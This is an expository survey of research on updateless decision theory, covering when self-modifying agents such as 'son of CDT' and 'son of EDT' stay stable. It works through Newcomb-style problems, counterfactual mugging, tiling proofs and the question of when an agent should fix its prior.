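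Demski admits that the robots are badly designed, though perhaps in a realistic way. The case shows that some agents cannot escape a misleading correlation by rewriting themselves early. It is weaker evidence that designers should prefer CDT, since they could instead build an agent that knows what it wants.

### The sons of CDT and EDT compared

The table sets the two sons side by side. In every case, the parent rewrites itself at 7am.

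| Case | Son of CDT | Son of EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque box B, scan at 6am | Takes both boxes | Takes box B only |
| Transparent boxes, scan at 6am, first look at 8am | Takes both boxes | Takes box B only, if full |
| Transparent boxes, scan at 6am, first look at 6:30 | Takes both boxes | Takes both boxes |
| Transparent boxes, scan at 8am, first look at 9am | Takes box B only, if full | Takes box B only, if full |
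| Prisoner's dilemma against a clone made at 6am | Defects | Cooperates |
| Retro blackmail, no news of the virus by 7am | Would pay | Would refuse |
| Evidential Blackmail, message at 8am | Refuses | Refuses |
| Evidential Blackmail, message at 6:30 | Refuses | Pays |
| Demski's robots | Smoke-lovers smoke | Smoke-lovers almost never smoke |

An agent cannot have observed something that its present choice could still influence, so CDT treats as settled everything that EDT treats as settled by observation at 7am. CDT also treats as settled everything in the past that the agent has not yet found out, while son of EDT does not. This difference helps son of EDT when the unknown facts include somebody's prediction of what it will do, as with the 6am scan, but hurts it when they are facts like the robots' tastes or the scandal, which would have been the same whatever policy the agent installed.

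## Proofs that an updateless agent leaves itself unchanged

CDT and EDT agents rewrite themselves because they expect to gain by it. If updateless agents also expected to gain by rewriting themselves, becoming updateless might be only an intermediate stage. An agent that installs a complete list of responses avoids this, because the list also covers later rewrites. But an agent that instead installs the updateless rule, and works out each response when it needs it, might examine that rule and want to change it.

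In March 2025, more than fifteen years after Dai proposed updateless decision theory, Demski and colleagues knew of no published proof that it tiles. They offered several, which they call mathematical sketches. They say that an agent at one moment *trusts* itself at another if it would not prefer to modify that other self, given the opportunity. Whether an agent trusts itself therefore depends on which modifications are possible.

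Earlier work on tiling studied agents that act only on what they can prove. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) explains that a machine about to edit its own code would want to be sure that whatever it proves afterwards is true. By Löb's theorem, if a formal system that includes arithmetic proves "if S is provable, then S is true", it also proves S. An agent that could prove this conditional for every S would therefore prove every sentence, including false ones. The *Löbian obstacle* is that a consistent agent therefore cannot give this general guarantee for a successor with the same axioms. *Working through a small tiling result* suggests partly avoiding the obstacle by proving that safety proofs will exist in the future instead of proving safety directly. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to probabilistic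 reasoning, and Demski and colleagues build on this. In the discussion of *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski reports having lost interest in the Löbian approach because probabilistic results seem strong enough and need less suspicious-looking solutions.

### Self-modifying acts and fairness

In the model of Demski and colleagues, a policy is a table with one response for each possible observation, and the agent's memories count as part of what it observes. Some acts are *self-modifying*, meaning they overwrite entries in the table. Every self-modifying act *a* has a double, *â*, that looks the same from outside but overwrites nothing. For a robot that can rewire itself with a soldering iron, the double is pretending to use the iron so convincingly that no observer could tell the difference.

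The *effective policy* of a self-modifying policy π, written eff(π), produces the same outward behaviour as π without any self-modification. Constructing it means replacing a self-modifying act with its double, writing the responses that act would have installed straight into the table, and repeating this until no self-modifying acts are left.

Suppose, for example, that an agent can edit its response to heads before the toss in counterfactual mugging.

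| Observation | Policy π | Effective policy eff(π) |
|---|---|---|
| Coin not yet tossed | Overwrite the response to heads with "pay" | Pretend to overwrite it |
| Heads | Refuse | Pay |

The agent that follows π never refuses, because it replaces the refusal entry before it sees heads. Since eff(π) contains no self-modifying acts, applying eff again changes nothing, so eff(eff(π)) = eff(π).

The model is limited to edits that always work and whose changes do not depend on the table's current contents. It also restricts the available acts so that every policy has exactly one effective policy, which rules out edits that undo each other in an endless loop.

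*Policy fairness* makes the idea of a fair problem precise. A problem is fair in this sense if, whenever eff(π<sub>1</sub>) = eff(π<sub>2</sub>),

E(*u* | π<sub>1</sub>) = E(*u* | π<sub>2</sub>),

where the agent calculates both expected values from its fixed prior. Omega can therefore reward an agent for what it would have done on heads, but not for having reached that response by editing itself.

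Any proof of tiling needs some assumption like this, because otherwise the environment could punish agents that stay as they are. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes a "mind police" case, in which a powerful Omega destroys any agent it judges to be using a certain decision theory.

Policy fairness is a condition on what the agent expects, so whether it holds depends on the agent's beliefs as well as the world. An updateless agent would edit itself if it wrongly believed that the mind police destroyed updateless agents. The condition also excludes some harmless reasons for editing. Everitt and colleagues mention rewrites that save computing time while leaving behaviour essentially the same. An agent that values the time saved will prefer to make such a rewrite.

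### An agent that chooses its whole policy at once

The later of the two versions of Dai's theory, which Dai published in 2010 and called UDT 1.1, chooses the whole policy at once by picking the π with the highest E(*u* | π). The argument about self-modification produces this kind of updateless agent. Demski and colleagues prove that, given policy fairness, for any self-modifying policy there is a policy that leaves the agent unchanged and that UDT 1.1 rates at least as highly.

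The proof is short. Let π<sub>m</sub> be any policy that includes a self-modifying act. Its effective policy, eff(π<sub>m</sub>), includes none. We know that

eff(π<sub>m</sub>) = eff(eff(π<sub>m</sub>)),

which means that π<sub>m</sub> and eff(π<sub>m</sub>) have the same effective policy. By policy fairness, then,

E(*u* | π<sub>m</sub>) = E(*u* | eff(π<sub>m</sub>)).

So for every self-modifying policy, there is an equally good one that does not self-modify. This proves the theorem that no self-modifying policy is strictly better than every policy that does not self-modify.

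In the coin example, overwriting the response to heads is worth $450 to the agent, but pretending to overwrite it and then paying is worth the same. UDT 1.1 can choose to pay on heads, so it doesn't need the edit.

The proof works for UDT 1.1 because the agent that ranks the policies also chooses every response in the policy it picks. An updateful agent does have a use for self-modification, because it cannot choose to pretend now that it has modified itself and then pay later.

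The proof requires only half of policy fairness, namely that a self-modifying policy is never better than its effective policy. It still holds if editing uses up resources or the environment penalizes it.

Demski and colleagues find the theorem unsatisfying because a single calculation decides everything the agent will do, leaving no later self for it to trust. Even if the agent repeats the calculation each time it acts, it never has to reason about what another version of itself will do. They also think it is unrealistic to build a powerful agent this way, because such an agent would have to do some new thinking in new situations.

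They want a result that satisfies what Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called the *Vingean principle* in 2013. The principle is that a tiling result should allow for an agent that cannot predict exactly what its later self will do, and so must trust that self based on more general facts about how it chooses. Demski writes in *Seeking Collaborators* that trusting someone is easy if you can precisely anticipate everything they will do. Demski makes the same complaint about tiling results that use *reflective oracles*, a mathematical device that lets a computation look ahead to the output of any computation, including itself, which real computers do not seem able to do.

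### An agent that chooses one response at a time

Dai's original version, UDT 1.0, is a more promising place to look for trust. It waits until it observes something and then works out only the response to that observation. After observing *o*, it performs the act *a* with the highest

E(*u* | π\*(*o*) = *a*),

where π\* is the agent's name for its own policy, whatever that turns out to be. The agent is still updateless, because it calculates the expected value from its prior and does not condition on having seen *o*. It asks how well things would go overall if its policy gave *a* as the response to *o*. But it may be uncertain about its other responses, which it has not yet worked out.

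This uncertainty can lead the agent to miscoordinate with itself. In an example from Demski and colleagues, an experimenter asks a UDT 1.0 agent to press either a red or a green button, erases its memory of doing so, tells it that this is the second time, and asks again. The agent gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. It knows these rules throughout.

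Pressing green twice is best, and UDT 1.1 would do it. But suppose UDT 1.0 assigns the same probability *g* to pressing green on the other occasion, whichever button it considers pressing now. Pressing green is then worth 10*g* and pressing red is worth 5(1 − *g*), so the agent presses red if *g* is less than one third. If *g* is 0.2, for example, green is worth $2 and red is worth $4, so the agent presses red both times and gets $5.

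The trouble arises because the experimenter tells the agent which occasion it is. The agent therefore observes something different on each occasion and has a separate response for each. If the two occasions looked identical, one response would cover both, and the agent would be comparing $10 with $5.

An agent that expects to press red has a reason to modify itself. Suppose that on the first occasion it can press green and also overwrite its response for the second occasion with "press green". Doing both is worth $10, while the best option that leaves the table unchanged is worth $4. UDT 1.0 will therefore make the edit, which makes it more like UDT 1.1. A proof that UDT 1.0 leaves itself unchanged has to exclude cases like this one.

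Demski and colleagues first exclude them with an assumption they call *policy coordination*. If a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's actual policy, then each response in it, considered on its own, must also look at least as good to the agent as the agent's actual response. The red and green buttons violate this condition when *g* is 0.2, because pressing green twice is better overall than pressing red twice, but pressing green on a single occasion looks worse.

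Given policy fairness and policy coordination, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying act. Suppose that after some observation *o* it strictly preferred one to every act that leaves it unmodified. Its actual policy π\* would then include a self-modifying act at *o*. By fairness, eff(π\*) is as good as π\*. By coordination, the response that eff(π\*) gives to *o* must look at least as good as the self-modifying act. But that response does not modify the agent, which contradicts the supposition.

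Demski and colleagues are not satisfied with this theorem either. The agent in it trusts itself because of what they call a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that its own decisions are good. They would like the agent to reach that conclusion by reasoning about how it makes decisions.

### Trusting a choice that the agent has not yet made

Their third theorem comes closer to this. Its five assumptions are easier to follow with an example. Suppose a UDT 1.0 agent decides in the morning what to pack and at noon which road to take. One of its morning options is to pack a coat and also overwrite its noon response with "take the mountain road".

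| Assumption | What it requires in the example |
|---|---|
| Limited self-modification | An edit changes one response other than its own, and the new response does not edit anything |
| Fine-grained fairness | Packing a coat and hard-wiring the mountain road is worth the same as packing a coat, pretending to hard-wire the road, and taking that road anyway |
| Faith in joint argmax | The agent expects to do at least as well by leaving the road to be whichever one belongs to the best combination of packing and road as it would by naming that road |
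| Action coordination | The agent is certain that the road which looks best at noon, considered by itself, is the one that belongs to the best combination |
| Knowledge of decision procedure | The agent is certain that at noon it will follow the UDT 1.0 rule, although it need not know which road the rule will select |

("Argmax" is the mathematical term for the option that gives the highest value, as opposed to the value itself.)

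The proof compares the value of hard-wiring the mountain road with the value of the agent's best morning act that edits nothing.

1. By fine-grained fairness, hard-wiring the road is worth the same as a particular combination in which the agent edits nothing in the morning and takes the mountain road at noon.
2. That combination cannot be worth more than the best combination in which the agent edits nothing in the morning.
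3. By faith in joint argmax, the agent expects to do at least that well if it makes the best morning choice and takes whichever road belongs to the best combination.
4. By action coordination, that road is also the one that looks best at noon by itself.
5. By knowledge of its decision procedure, the agent is already certain that it will take the road that looks best at noon. Supposing that it will do so therefore adds nothing, and what remains is the value of the best morning act that edits nothing.

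Hard-wiring the choice of road is therefore no better than leaving the noon response alone. The agent can conclude this without knowing which road it will take, because it relies on the general fact that its later self will follow the UDT 1.0 rule. This is the kind of reasoning that the Vingean principle requires.

Demski and colleagues also give an earlier version of the proof with a stronger coordination assumption, that learning one of its responses never changes which response looks best to the agent for another observation. This excludes the red and green buttons, since an agent that learns it pressed green the first time should press green again, and likewise for red. Action coordination allows the buttons if *g* is more than one third, because green then looks best on each occasion and belongs to the best pair.

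### Weaknesses of the proof

Most of the difficulty lies in the assumption called faith in joint argmax. Suppose the agent values the best combination, which includes the mountain road, at 75. But it expects only 70 if it leaves the choice of road to its noon self, because it is not sure the noon calculation will pick a road that good. Hard-wiring the mountain road then gains 5, so the agent will want to do it. The assumption rules this out by requiring the agent to value its future choice at 75 or more before it knows what that choice is.

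Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next move in chess will be before you know what the move is. They consider it almost a violation of the Vingean principle. The agent doesn't have to predict what its later self will do, but it has to estimate the quality of the result as well as if it could. (Overestimating it would also do, which is hardly reassuring.)

The proof also requires the agent to be very good at reasoning about itself, since it must have expectations about its own expectations. Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed a consistent way to do this in 2013, but no real computer could carry it out. A further problem is how an agent with limited computation should treat its early beliefs.

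The limit of one response per edit is also severe. A real program could replace its entire decision procedure in a single step, and the argument about self-modification is about rewrites of that kind. Demski and colleagues expect that the limit could be relaxed considerably, but they doubt that it will disappear for agents that learn from experience. An agent cannot learn whether a permanent change to itself was a good idea, because it will not have seen all the consequences at any finite time.

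Demski continued this work in a second paper, *Communication & Trust*, which he describes in *Understanding Trust: Project Update* as an incremental improvement. In this paper, the agent thinks that any act might disrupt its own computation, whereas the earlier work treated self-modifying acts as a separate class that always succeed and have known effects. The new assumption is more realistic, since agents can change themselves without meaning to. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a Mars rover that damages its computer by running into a rock. In notes from October 2025, Demski traces the paper to a suggestion by the mathematician Scott Garrabrant that different instances of an updateless agent might communicate with each other.

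*Tiling Without Omniscience* tries to weaken the assumption of faith in joint argmax. If the agent loses at most ε by leaving the noon choice open, then no permitted edit can beat leaving itself unchanged by more than ε. In the example above, ε would be 5. An agent that faces the same kind of choice many times can learn how good its choices turn out to be, and under certain conditions its average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. One way to meet these conditions is to keep trying every combination of responses forever, but less and less often. The agent can do this without making irreversible edits, because it can try an edit's double together with the response that the edit would have installed.

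Even if the average shrinks, the agent could still strongly prefer to edit itself in a few of the rounds, and if the edit is permanent, one such round is enough. The result is also of little help to an agent that has to decide whether to replace its decision procedure before it has learned anything about how well it chooses.

### Stable agents that are not updateless

A proof that updateless agents leave themselves unchanged would not show that every stable agent is updateless. In Everitt and colleagues' model, updateful agents that judge rewrites by their current utility function are also stable.

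These agents are stable because what they observe may depend on their outward acts but not on how they have modified themselves. Everitt and colleagues call this assumption *modification independence*. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) makes the same assumption in studying the worst that can happen when agents reason imperfectly. Modification independence is much stronger than policy fairness. Omega satisfies policy fairness, because it treats all agents with the same effective policy alike, but it violates modification independence.

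An updateful agent might also leave itself unchanged because it thinks predictors are very unlikely. Suppose it gives a probability of one in a million to meeting Omega before a coin toss, and can rewrite itself to pay on heads. If the rewrite gains $450 when Omega appears, it is worth $0.00045. The agent will rewrite itself if doing so is free, but not if it costs a tenth of a cent.

Such an agent is stable only while it remains ignorant or sceptical of predictors. If it meets one, it will probably conclude that it could meet others, and it may then rewrite itself to prepare for them.

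### Different updateless agents that are all stable

Son of CDT is updateless, so its stability is no objection to the claim that all stable agents are updateless. But son of CDT and son of EDT can disagree forever, which counts against the hope that agents with different starting points would become more alike as they improved themselves.

The proof for UDT 1.1 compares the value of a self-modifying policy with the value of its effective policy, and does not depend on how the agent calculated either value. The agent could use evidential probabilities or cut the arrows in a causal diagram, and it could have fixed its prior at any time. It has no strict preference for modifying itself as long as it chooses a whole policy by one fixed standard, and that standard gives the same value to any two policies with the same effective policy.

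Four hypothetical agents differ only in when they rewrite themselves and which theory they start from. At 7:30, Omega scans each agent to set up Newcomb's problem with an opaque box B, and separately tosses a coin for counterfactual mugging. Each agent learns at 7:45 that the coin landed heads, and makes its choices at 9am.

| Stable agent | Newcomb's problem | Counterfactual mugging |
|---|---|---|
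| Son of CDT, rewritten at 7am | Takes box B only | Pays |
| Son of CDT, rewritten at 8am | Takes both boxes | Refuses |
| Son of EDT, rewritten at 7am | Takes box B only | Pays |
| Son of EDT, rewritten at 8am | Takes box B only | Refuses |

None of the four agents wants to become any of the others. By the 7am causal agent's standards, adopting the 8am agent's policy would mean giving up nearly a million dollars in Newcomb's problem. The 8am agent chooses after the scan, so by its standards, adopting the 7am agent's policy would mean giving up $1,000.

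The date of the prior and the way of evaluating policies are therefore separate choices. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* notes that every updateful theory has an updateless version, which recommends the choices that an agent's past self would have agreed to commit to. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) uses diagrams that represent agents' decision rules alongside their acts. It treats functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares defend, as a combination of updatelessness with a different notion of causality.

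Becoming updateless does not settle which notion of causality to use. In a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of a program, each player makes one choice and observes nothing first, so choosing a policy is no different from choosing an act. According to *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, the same is true of the twin version of any game in which each player makes one choice without observing anything. Updatelessness therefore does not remove the disagreement between son of CDT and son of EDT over a clone made before the rewrite.

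Stability is also no guarantee that an agent has corrected its faults, since son of CDT is stable and still pays the retro blackmailer.

### Indifference to becoming updateful

The theorems of Demski and colleagues rule out a strict preference for self-modification, but they allow an agent to be indifferent between modifying itself and staying the same. Like Yudkowsky's satisficer, such an agent is reflectively consistent but might not be reflectively stable.

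An updateless agent can be in this position too, if it is certain that nobody will ever reward or punish it for what it would have done in other situations. It then expects to do equally well whether or not it becomes updateful, so it would prefer to switch if updateful code were slightly shorter or faster. If it switched and Omega turned up after all, it would refuse to pay.

If the agent instead gives Omega some chance of appearing, and updateful code saves it nothing, becoming updateful has a small expected cost and no benefit. If that chance is one in a million, as before, the expected cost is $0.00045, exactly what the updateful agent considered earlier would expect to gain by becoming updateless.

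## How the moment of modification fixes the agent's judgement

Of the four stable agents, the two that rewrote themselves at 7am pay Omega and the two that rewrote themselves at 8am refuse, even though by 9am they all know the coin landed heads. They disagree because each still ranks policies by the beliefs it had when it rewrote itself. An agent that rewrites itself at a bad time may therefore be stuck with bad judgement.

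### What the agent can still learn

An agent can still learn after a rewrite, because its policy can prescribe one act after ten wet days in a row and another after ten dry ones. Suppose an agent expects to prefer avocado sandwiches, then finds that it likes hummus better. It will order hummus, because even by its original prior, the best policy was to try both and order whichever tasted better.

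What the agent can no longer change is its view of how to respond to each observation. In a problem where no branch affects another, an agent that rewrote itself at time *m* responds to an observation *o* with the act *a* that has the highest

Σ<sub>b</sub> P<sub>m</sub>(b) × P<sub>m</sub>(*o* | b) × U(b, *a*).

Here P<sub>m</sub>(b) is the probability the agent gave to branch b when it rewrote itself, and P<sub>m</sub>(*o* | b) is the probability it then gave to observing *o* in that branch. What the agent later observes determines which *o* goes into the formula, but both probabilities keep the values they had at *m*. When branches do affect one another, as in counterfactual mugging, the agent's beliefs at *m* also determine how much weight it gives to those effects.

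### A coin of unknown bias

Demski and colleagues use a variant of counterfactual mugging to show when an updateless agent acts on what it learns. Omega picks a coin whose chance of landing heads is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. Before the toss that counts, Omega makes some practice tosses so that the agent can estimate the bias, and then the game goes on as before. The agent's best policy depends on which practice tosses Omega imagines the agent having seen.

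Suppose Omega imagines the same practice tosses that the agent really saw. Then the agent's payoff after one series of tosses doesn't depend on what it would do after any other, so it can treat each series as a separate game. As in the original game, it should pay if it gives tails a chance of more than 1/11, that is, if its probability *q* for heads is below 10/11. After *h* heads in *n* practice tosses, *q* is (*h* + 1)/(*n* + 2), so the values after ten tosses are as follows.

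| Heads in ten practice tosses | Chance that the next toss lands heads | Value of paying |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/12 | $908 |
| 5 | 1/2 | $450 |
| 9 | 10/12 | $83 |
| 10 | 11/12 | −$8 |

The agent therefore pays unless all ten tosses landed heads. It is updateless, but here it acts as it would if it updated on the practice tosses and then chose a policy for the toss that counts.

In the other version, Omega considers every series of practice tosses that the agent might have seen. On tails, it pays the $1,000 with a probability equal to the agent's total probability of handing over the money. Let P(*s* | heads) be the probability of a particular series *s* if the final toss lands heads, and suppose Omega weights each series by this number. Before any tosses, the agent thinks the final one is equally likely to land either way, so adding "pay after *s*" to its policy is worth

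½ × P(*s* | heads) × $1,000 − ½ × P(*s* | heads) × $100 = $450 × P(*s* | heads).

This is positive for every series, so the agent pays no matter what it sees. Even after a thousand heads in a row, when it gives tails a chance of only 1 in 1,002, it still hands over the $100.

An agent that first gets the chance to rewrite itself after ten practice heads would refuse to pay in either version. Given its beliefs at that point, paying is worth −$8 even if it secures the whole prize on tails, and it secures only part of the prize when Omega averages over other series. So two agents with the same original prior and the same memories can respond differently to the practice tosses, because one chose its policy before seeing them and the other after.

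*Doubts about Updatelessness* works through a similar game with smaller sums. A hint is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a second bit matches it with probability ¾. If the second bit is 0, Omega asks for $1. If it is 1, Omega pays $2 to an agent that would have paid the $1. An agent that ignores the hint and always pays expects ½ × $2 − ½ × $1 = $0.50. If Omega keeps the hint fixed when it imagines the other outcome, the agent does better by refusing when the hint is 0 and paying when it is 1. This policy is worth ½ × (¾ × $2 − ¼ × $1) = $0.625, so the agent loses nothing by reading the hint before choosing a policy.

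The result changes if Omega always imagines the agent seeing a hint of 0, whatever the real hint is. An agent that reads a hint of 0 before choosing its policy expects that it will probably be asked to pay, so it refuses. Omega therefore never pays this agent, even when the real hint is 1. An agent that chooses its policy before reading the hint installs "pay if the hint is 0, refuse if it is 1". This policy earns $2 whenever the second bit is 1 and loses $1 only when both bits are 0, so its expected value is ½ × $2 − ⅜ × $1 = $0.625.

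*Doubts about Updatelessness* concludes that an agent should update on everything that will stay the same in the predictor's imagined case before it chooses a policy. The agent loses nothing by waiting for this information. But it has to know what its predictors will hold fixed, and it must judge this using the beliefs it has before it rewrites itself.

### Priors that misread the evidence

An inaccurate prior may do little harm if the agent knows how to interpret the evidence. Suppose an agent believes that 1 per cent of days are wet, when in fact 50 per cent are. It knows that dark clouds appear on 99 per cent of wet days and 1 per cent of dry ones. When it sees dark clouds, it gives rain a probability of 50 per cent, which is too low but still high enough to make an umbrella worth carrying.

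Now suppose the agent is right about how often it rains but believes that dark clouds appear on 1 per cent of wet days and 99 per cent of dry ones, the reverse of the truth. When it sees dark clouds, it thinks the chance of rain is 1 per cent and leaves the umbrella at home. It gets soaked on nearly every wet day and carries an umbrella on nearly every dry one.

After enough soakings, the agent may correct itself, if its prior allowed that dark clouds might mean rain. But under some priors, each soaking makes the agent more confident of staying dry next time. A commenter on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* cites Yudkowsky's example of an *anti-Laplacian* prior, under which the more often something has happened, the less likely it is to happen again. An agent with this prior moves further from the truth with every observation. If it has installed the policy that looks best under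 such a prior, it will go out under dark clouds without an umbrella for as long as the policy lasts.

An updateful agent that never questioned its prior would get just as wet. In the discussion of *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, Wei Dai similarly asks whether bad priors are a special problem for updateless agents. An updateful agent might be convinced that a god will reward it after death for never eating apples, and so never eat one. Demski, who wrote the essay, agrees but thinks updateless agents have a further problem that is harder to solve.

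The essay illustrates this with Lizard World. The agent's prior gives some chance *λ* to finding itself in a world of lizards who approve of updateful behaviour. They will pay *R* dollars to any agent that would have refused Omega on Earth. By that prior, refusing Omega on Earth is the better policy if

*λR* > (1 − *λ*) × 450.

If *λ* is one half, any reward above $450 is enough. If *λ* is one in a million, the lizards have to offer about $450 million, which is possible because they are imaginary and the reward can be any size. The agent then refuses Omega even after it has seen that it is on Earth. If the lizards instead rewarded agents that would leave their umbrellas at home on Earth, the agent would leave its umbrella at home and get wet.

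An updateful agent stops considering Lizard World once it sees that it is on Earth. An updateless agent cannot, because what it does on Earth affects what it would have received in Lizard World. Its designers also cannot easily give it a prior that excludes Lizard World. As *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* points out, an agent needs a broad prior to learn which world it is in, and a broad prior gives some probability to many strange worlds.

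In another of the essay's examples, Omega returns every week and asks for another $100 because of the same coin toss. Had the coin landed the other way, Omega would have paid the agent $10,000 every week. By the hundredth week, the agent has paid a total of $10,000 for the sake of an outcome it has known for almost two years didn't happen. Judged by the agent's prior, the hundredth payment is still as good a bargain as the first. One commenter objected that this is no different from agreeing once to a recurring payment, and Demski conceded that the example mostly persuades people who already share the intuition.

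The essay considers a remedy called *eventual learning*. The agent judges policies by a prior that lags behind what it knows but keeps moving forward, so that it eventually takes every fact into account. Such an agent would pay Omega for some weeks and then stop. This makes it dynamically inconsistent. If the agent can foresee at the start that it will stop paying, it has a reason to rewrite itself to continue.

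*Open-minded updatelessness* proposes a narrower change, in which an agent revises its prior when it becomes aware of possibilities it had never conceived of. This differs from updating because a prior doesn't cover possibilities that the agent could not have described. But other agents could exploit these revisions by choosing what to bring to its attention and when. The paper gives one condition for being optimal in advance and another for being safe from exploitation, and shows that the two cannot in general both hold when an agent's awareness can grow in this way.

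### Rewriting early and rewriting late

Rewriting itself early protects the agent in more problems, because a causal agent can still influence more of the predictions and an evidential agent has learned the results of fewer of them. But if the agent waits, it can use better judgement when it rewrites itself.

A toy calculation shows how the two might balance. Suppose that mistakes built into the policy will cost the agent an expected $1,000,000 if it rewrites itself on the day it is switched on, and that each day of learning first halves this figure. Suppose also that each day of waiting costs an expected $10,000 in its dealings with predictors. After *n* days, the total cost is

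$1,000,000 / 2<sup>*n*</sup> + $10,000 × *n*.

The agent's loss is $1,000,000 if it modifies itself on the first day, falls to $75,625 if it waits six days, and then rises again. But to find the best day, the agent has to know from the beginning how poor its judgement is, and an immature agent may be as bad at estimating this as at anything else.

In principle, the agent need not wait. Demski remarks in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019) that deciding earlier is always better if one of the options is to decide later. An agent could commit firmly on matters it already understands and instruct itself to keep learning before it settles the rest. But if its judgement is poor, it may commit immediately on questions it should have left open.

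In *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, Cole Wyeth, who studies mathematical theories of agents, considers the extreme case of an agent that follows evidential decision theory (EDT) and starts rewriting itself as soon as it exists. Wyeth thinks it is clearly unsafe to give a new agent the tools to modify itself unless someone can undo the changes and restart it. He thinks no decision theory would do well under those conditions, so he does not count this as an objection to EDT in particular.

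With luck, an agent might have to do a lot of mathematics before it discovers any reason to rewrite itself, and learn something useful along the way. Or its designers might find a prior under which nearly all commitments look bad until the agent is well informed. Wyeth would like to see such a prior but does not know of one.

Designers face a related problem when they choose the prior themselves. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* describes designers who have narrowed their own prior to two candidates but cannot tell which is right. An AI could work it out. However, an AI that gave both candidates equal weight would cause a catastrophe by the standards of the first. The designers would surely want the AI to find the correct prior and use only that one. Demski takes this as a reason for an agent to remain updateful about which prior it ought to have.

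### Choosing a program before doing the mathematics

So far, the agents have been uncertain only about facts such as the bias of a coin. Real agents are also uncertain about mathematics, because calculations take time. Omega could replace the coin with the trillionth digit of π, treating an odd digit as heads and an even one as tails. An agent may want to commit to paying before it calculates the digit, just as it would before a toss, but once it finds that the digit is odd, it would rather refuse.

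In 2016 the mathematician Scott Garrabrant argued that a self-modifying agent whose computing power grows over time is already updateless about mathematics. Suppose the agent has an hour of computing time today and will have a year's worth later. It cannot finish long calculations in its hour, but it can choose the program its successor will run. That program can do the calculations and respond to the results in whatever way the earlier agent thought best. By choosing the program, the agent therefore chooses a policy, with the results of calculations taking the place of observations.

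The predecessor rewrote itself into a successor that follows a choice made without knowing those results, so the successor is updateless about them. Garrabrant concluded that, for an agent in this position, "son of X" and "the updateless version of X" are two names for the same thing. X could be any decision theory that the limited agent uses to choose the program.

Garrabrant has also explained why it is harder to be updateless about mathematics than about a coin. An agent uncertain only about the coin hands control to a simple table, which it understands completely, but an agent uncertain about mathematics has to hand control to something more powerful than itself that it does not understand.

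Dai, who had proposed something similar in 2011, replied that it is hard to decide how long the limited agent should think before it chooses. If it has too little time, its probabilities for mathematical statements may be so erratic that it picks a terrible program. If it has too much, it works out facts that it would have done better to remain updateless about, and loses out to other agents in bargaining. Rival developers would also have a reason to cut the thinking short so that their own systems could commit first. Dai did not know how to avoid this. Garrabrant had no solution either, but planned to make the amount of thinking a parameter and prove that large enough values give good results on sufficiently distant problems.

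Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) examines a design of this kind. The agent uses a *logical inductor*, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it runs. The agent runs the inductor briefly, uses the rough probabilities to choose a program, and lets that program consult the results of a much longer run.

Choosing a policy early helps the agent in a version of Newcomb's problem where the predictor has less computing power than the agent. An agent that thinks for long enough before choosing can work out what the predictor did. It then treats the contents of box B as known and takes both boxes, and a predictor that expects this leaves box B empty. If the agent chooses early, the predictor can retrace the short calculation behind the choice. The agent can then get box B filled by installing a policy of taking only that box, which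 it follows even after working out what is inside.

The agent has to choose after its beliefs have become sensible but before it works out anything that it would do better to be updateless about. Demski found no principled way to locate this point. Choosing earlier lets the agent pay Omega even when the digit is easy to calculate, but the agent must then trust cruder beliefs. Letting the agent decide how long to think doesn't fully solve the problem. *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* points out that this works only if the agent's early beliefs are good enough for it to recognise how bad they are, and logical inductors guarantee almost nothing about beliefs at that stage.

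*Doubts about Updatelessness* questions whether being updateless about mathematics makes sense. Omega has to imagine an agent in a world where a digit of π is different, and there is no such world. Suppose the digit is even and two agents know this. To imagine it being odd, Omega tampers with the calculations it can find inside each agent. The first agent also calculates the digit by an obscure method that Omega misses. The imagined version of this agent still gets an even digit when Omega asks it for money, so it realizes that it is imaginary and pays, since paying costs the real agent nothing. The imagined version of the second agent gets an odd digit, believes it, and refuses to pay. In reality, the first agent receives $1,000 and the second receives nothing because they do arithmetic differently, which makes the problem unfair by the usual standard.

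A commenter on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* suggests one response, which is to be updateless about observations and updateful about calculations. Such an agent never has a motive to avoid thinking clearly. It would lose money to Omega in the game with the digit of π, which the commenter accepts because such games are probably rare. The researcher Martín Soto, who wrote the essay, replies that no sharp boundary separates an agent's calculations from its observations, and that other agents may still take advantage of one that updates on its calculations.

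### Learning and strategic advantage

Soto doubts that any choice of moment gives an agent all the benefits of both learning and commitment. If an agent's acts depend on what it learns, it can adapt to its circumstances, but other agents can exploit that dependence. For example, an agent that pays whenever it is threatened responds sensibly to each threat but gives blackmailers a reason to send more. An agent that ignores what it learns is harder to manipulate, but it may act foolishly in situations where its prior was wrong.

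If the agent knew exactly when a fact would be useful, it could have both benefits. Suppose the only use for the trillionth digit of π, apart from Omega's game, is to answer a question on a television quiz. The agent could install a policy of using the digit on the quiz and paying Omega whatever the digit is. But agents seldom know this precisely which facts they will need, or who will try to exploit their knowledge. Learning everything first and then deciding what to use does not help. Either that decision depends on what the agent has learned, in which case others can exploit it, or the agent fixed it beforehand and was already updateless.

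Demski answers that an agent might pay the weekly mugger for some weeks and then stop, which would gain some of the benefit of commitment without giving up too much. Soto agrees that an agent can treat different demands differently, but points out that it must still either pay or refuse each one.

Yudkowsky objected to a different part of Soto's argument, the description of updateless agents as afraid of information. For an updateless agent, he wrote, learning is just reacting to new information the way its past self would have wanted. It therefore never needs to stay ignorant, unless someone punishes it merely for having learned something. He expects that anyone who did so would end up worse off.

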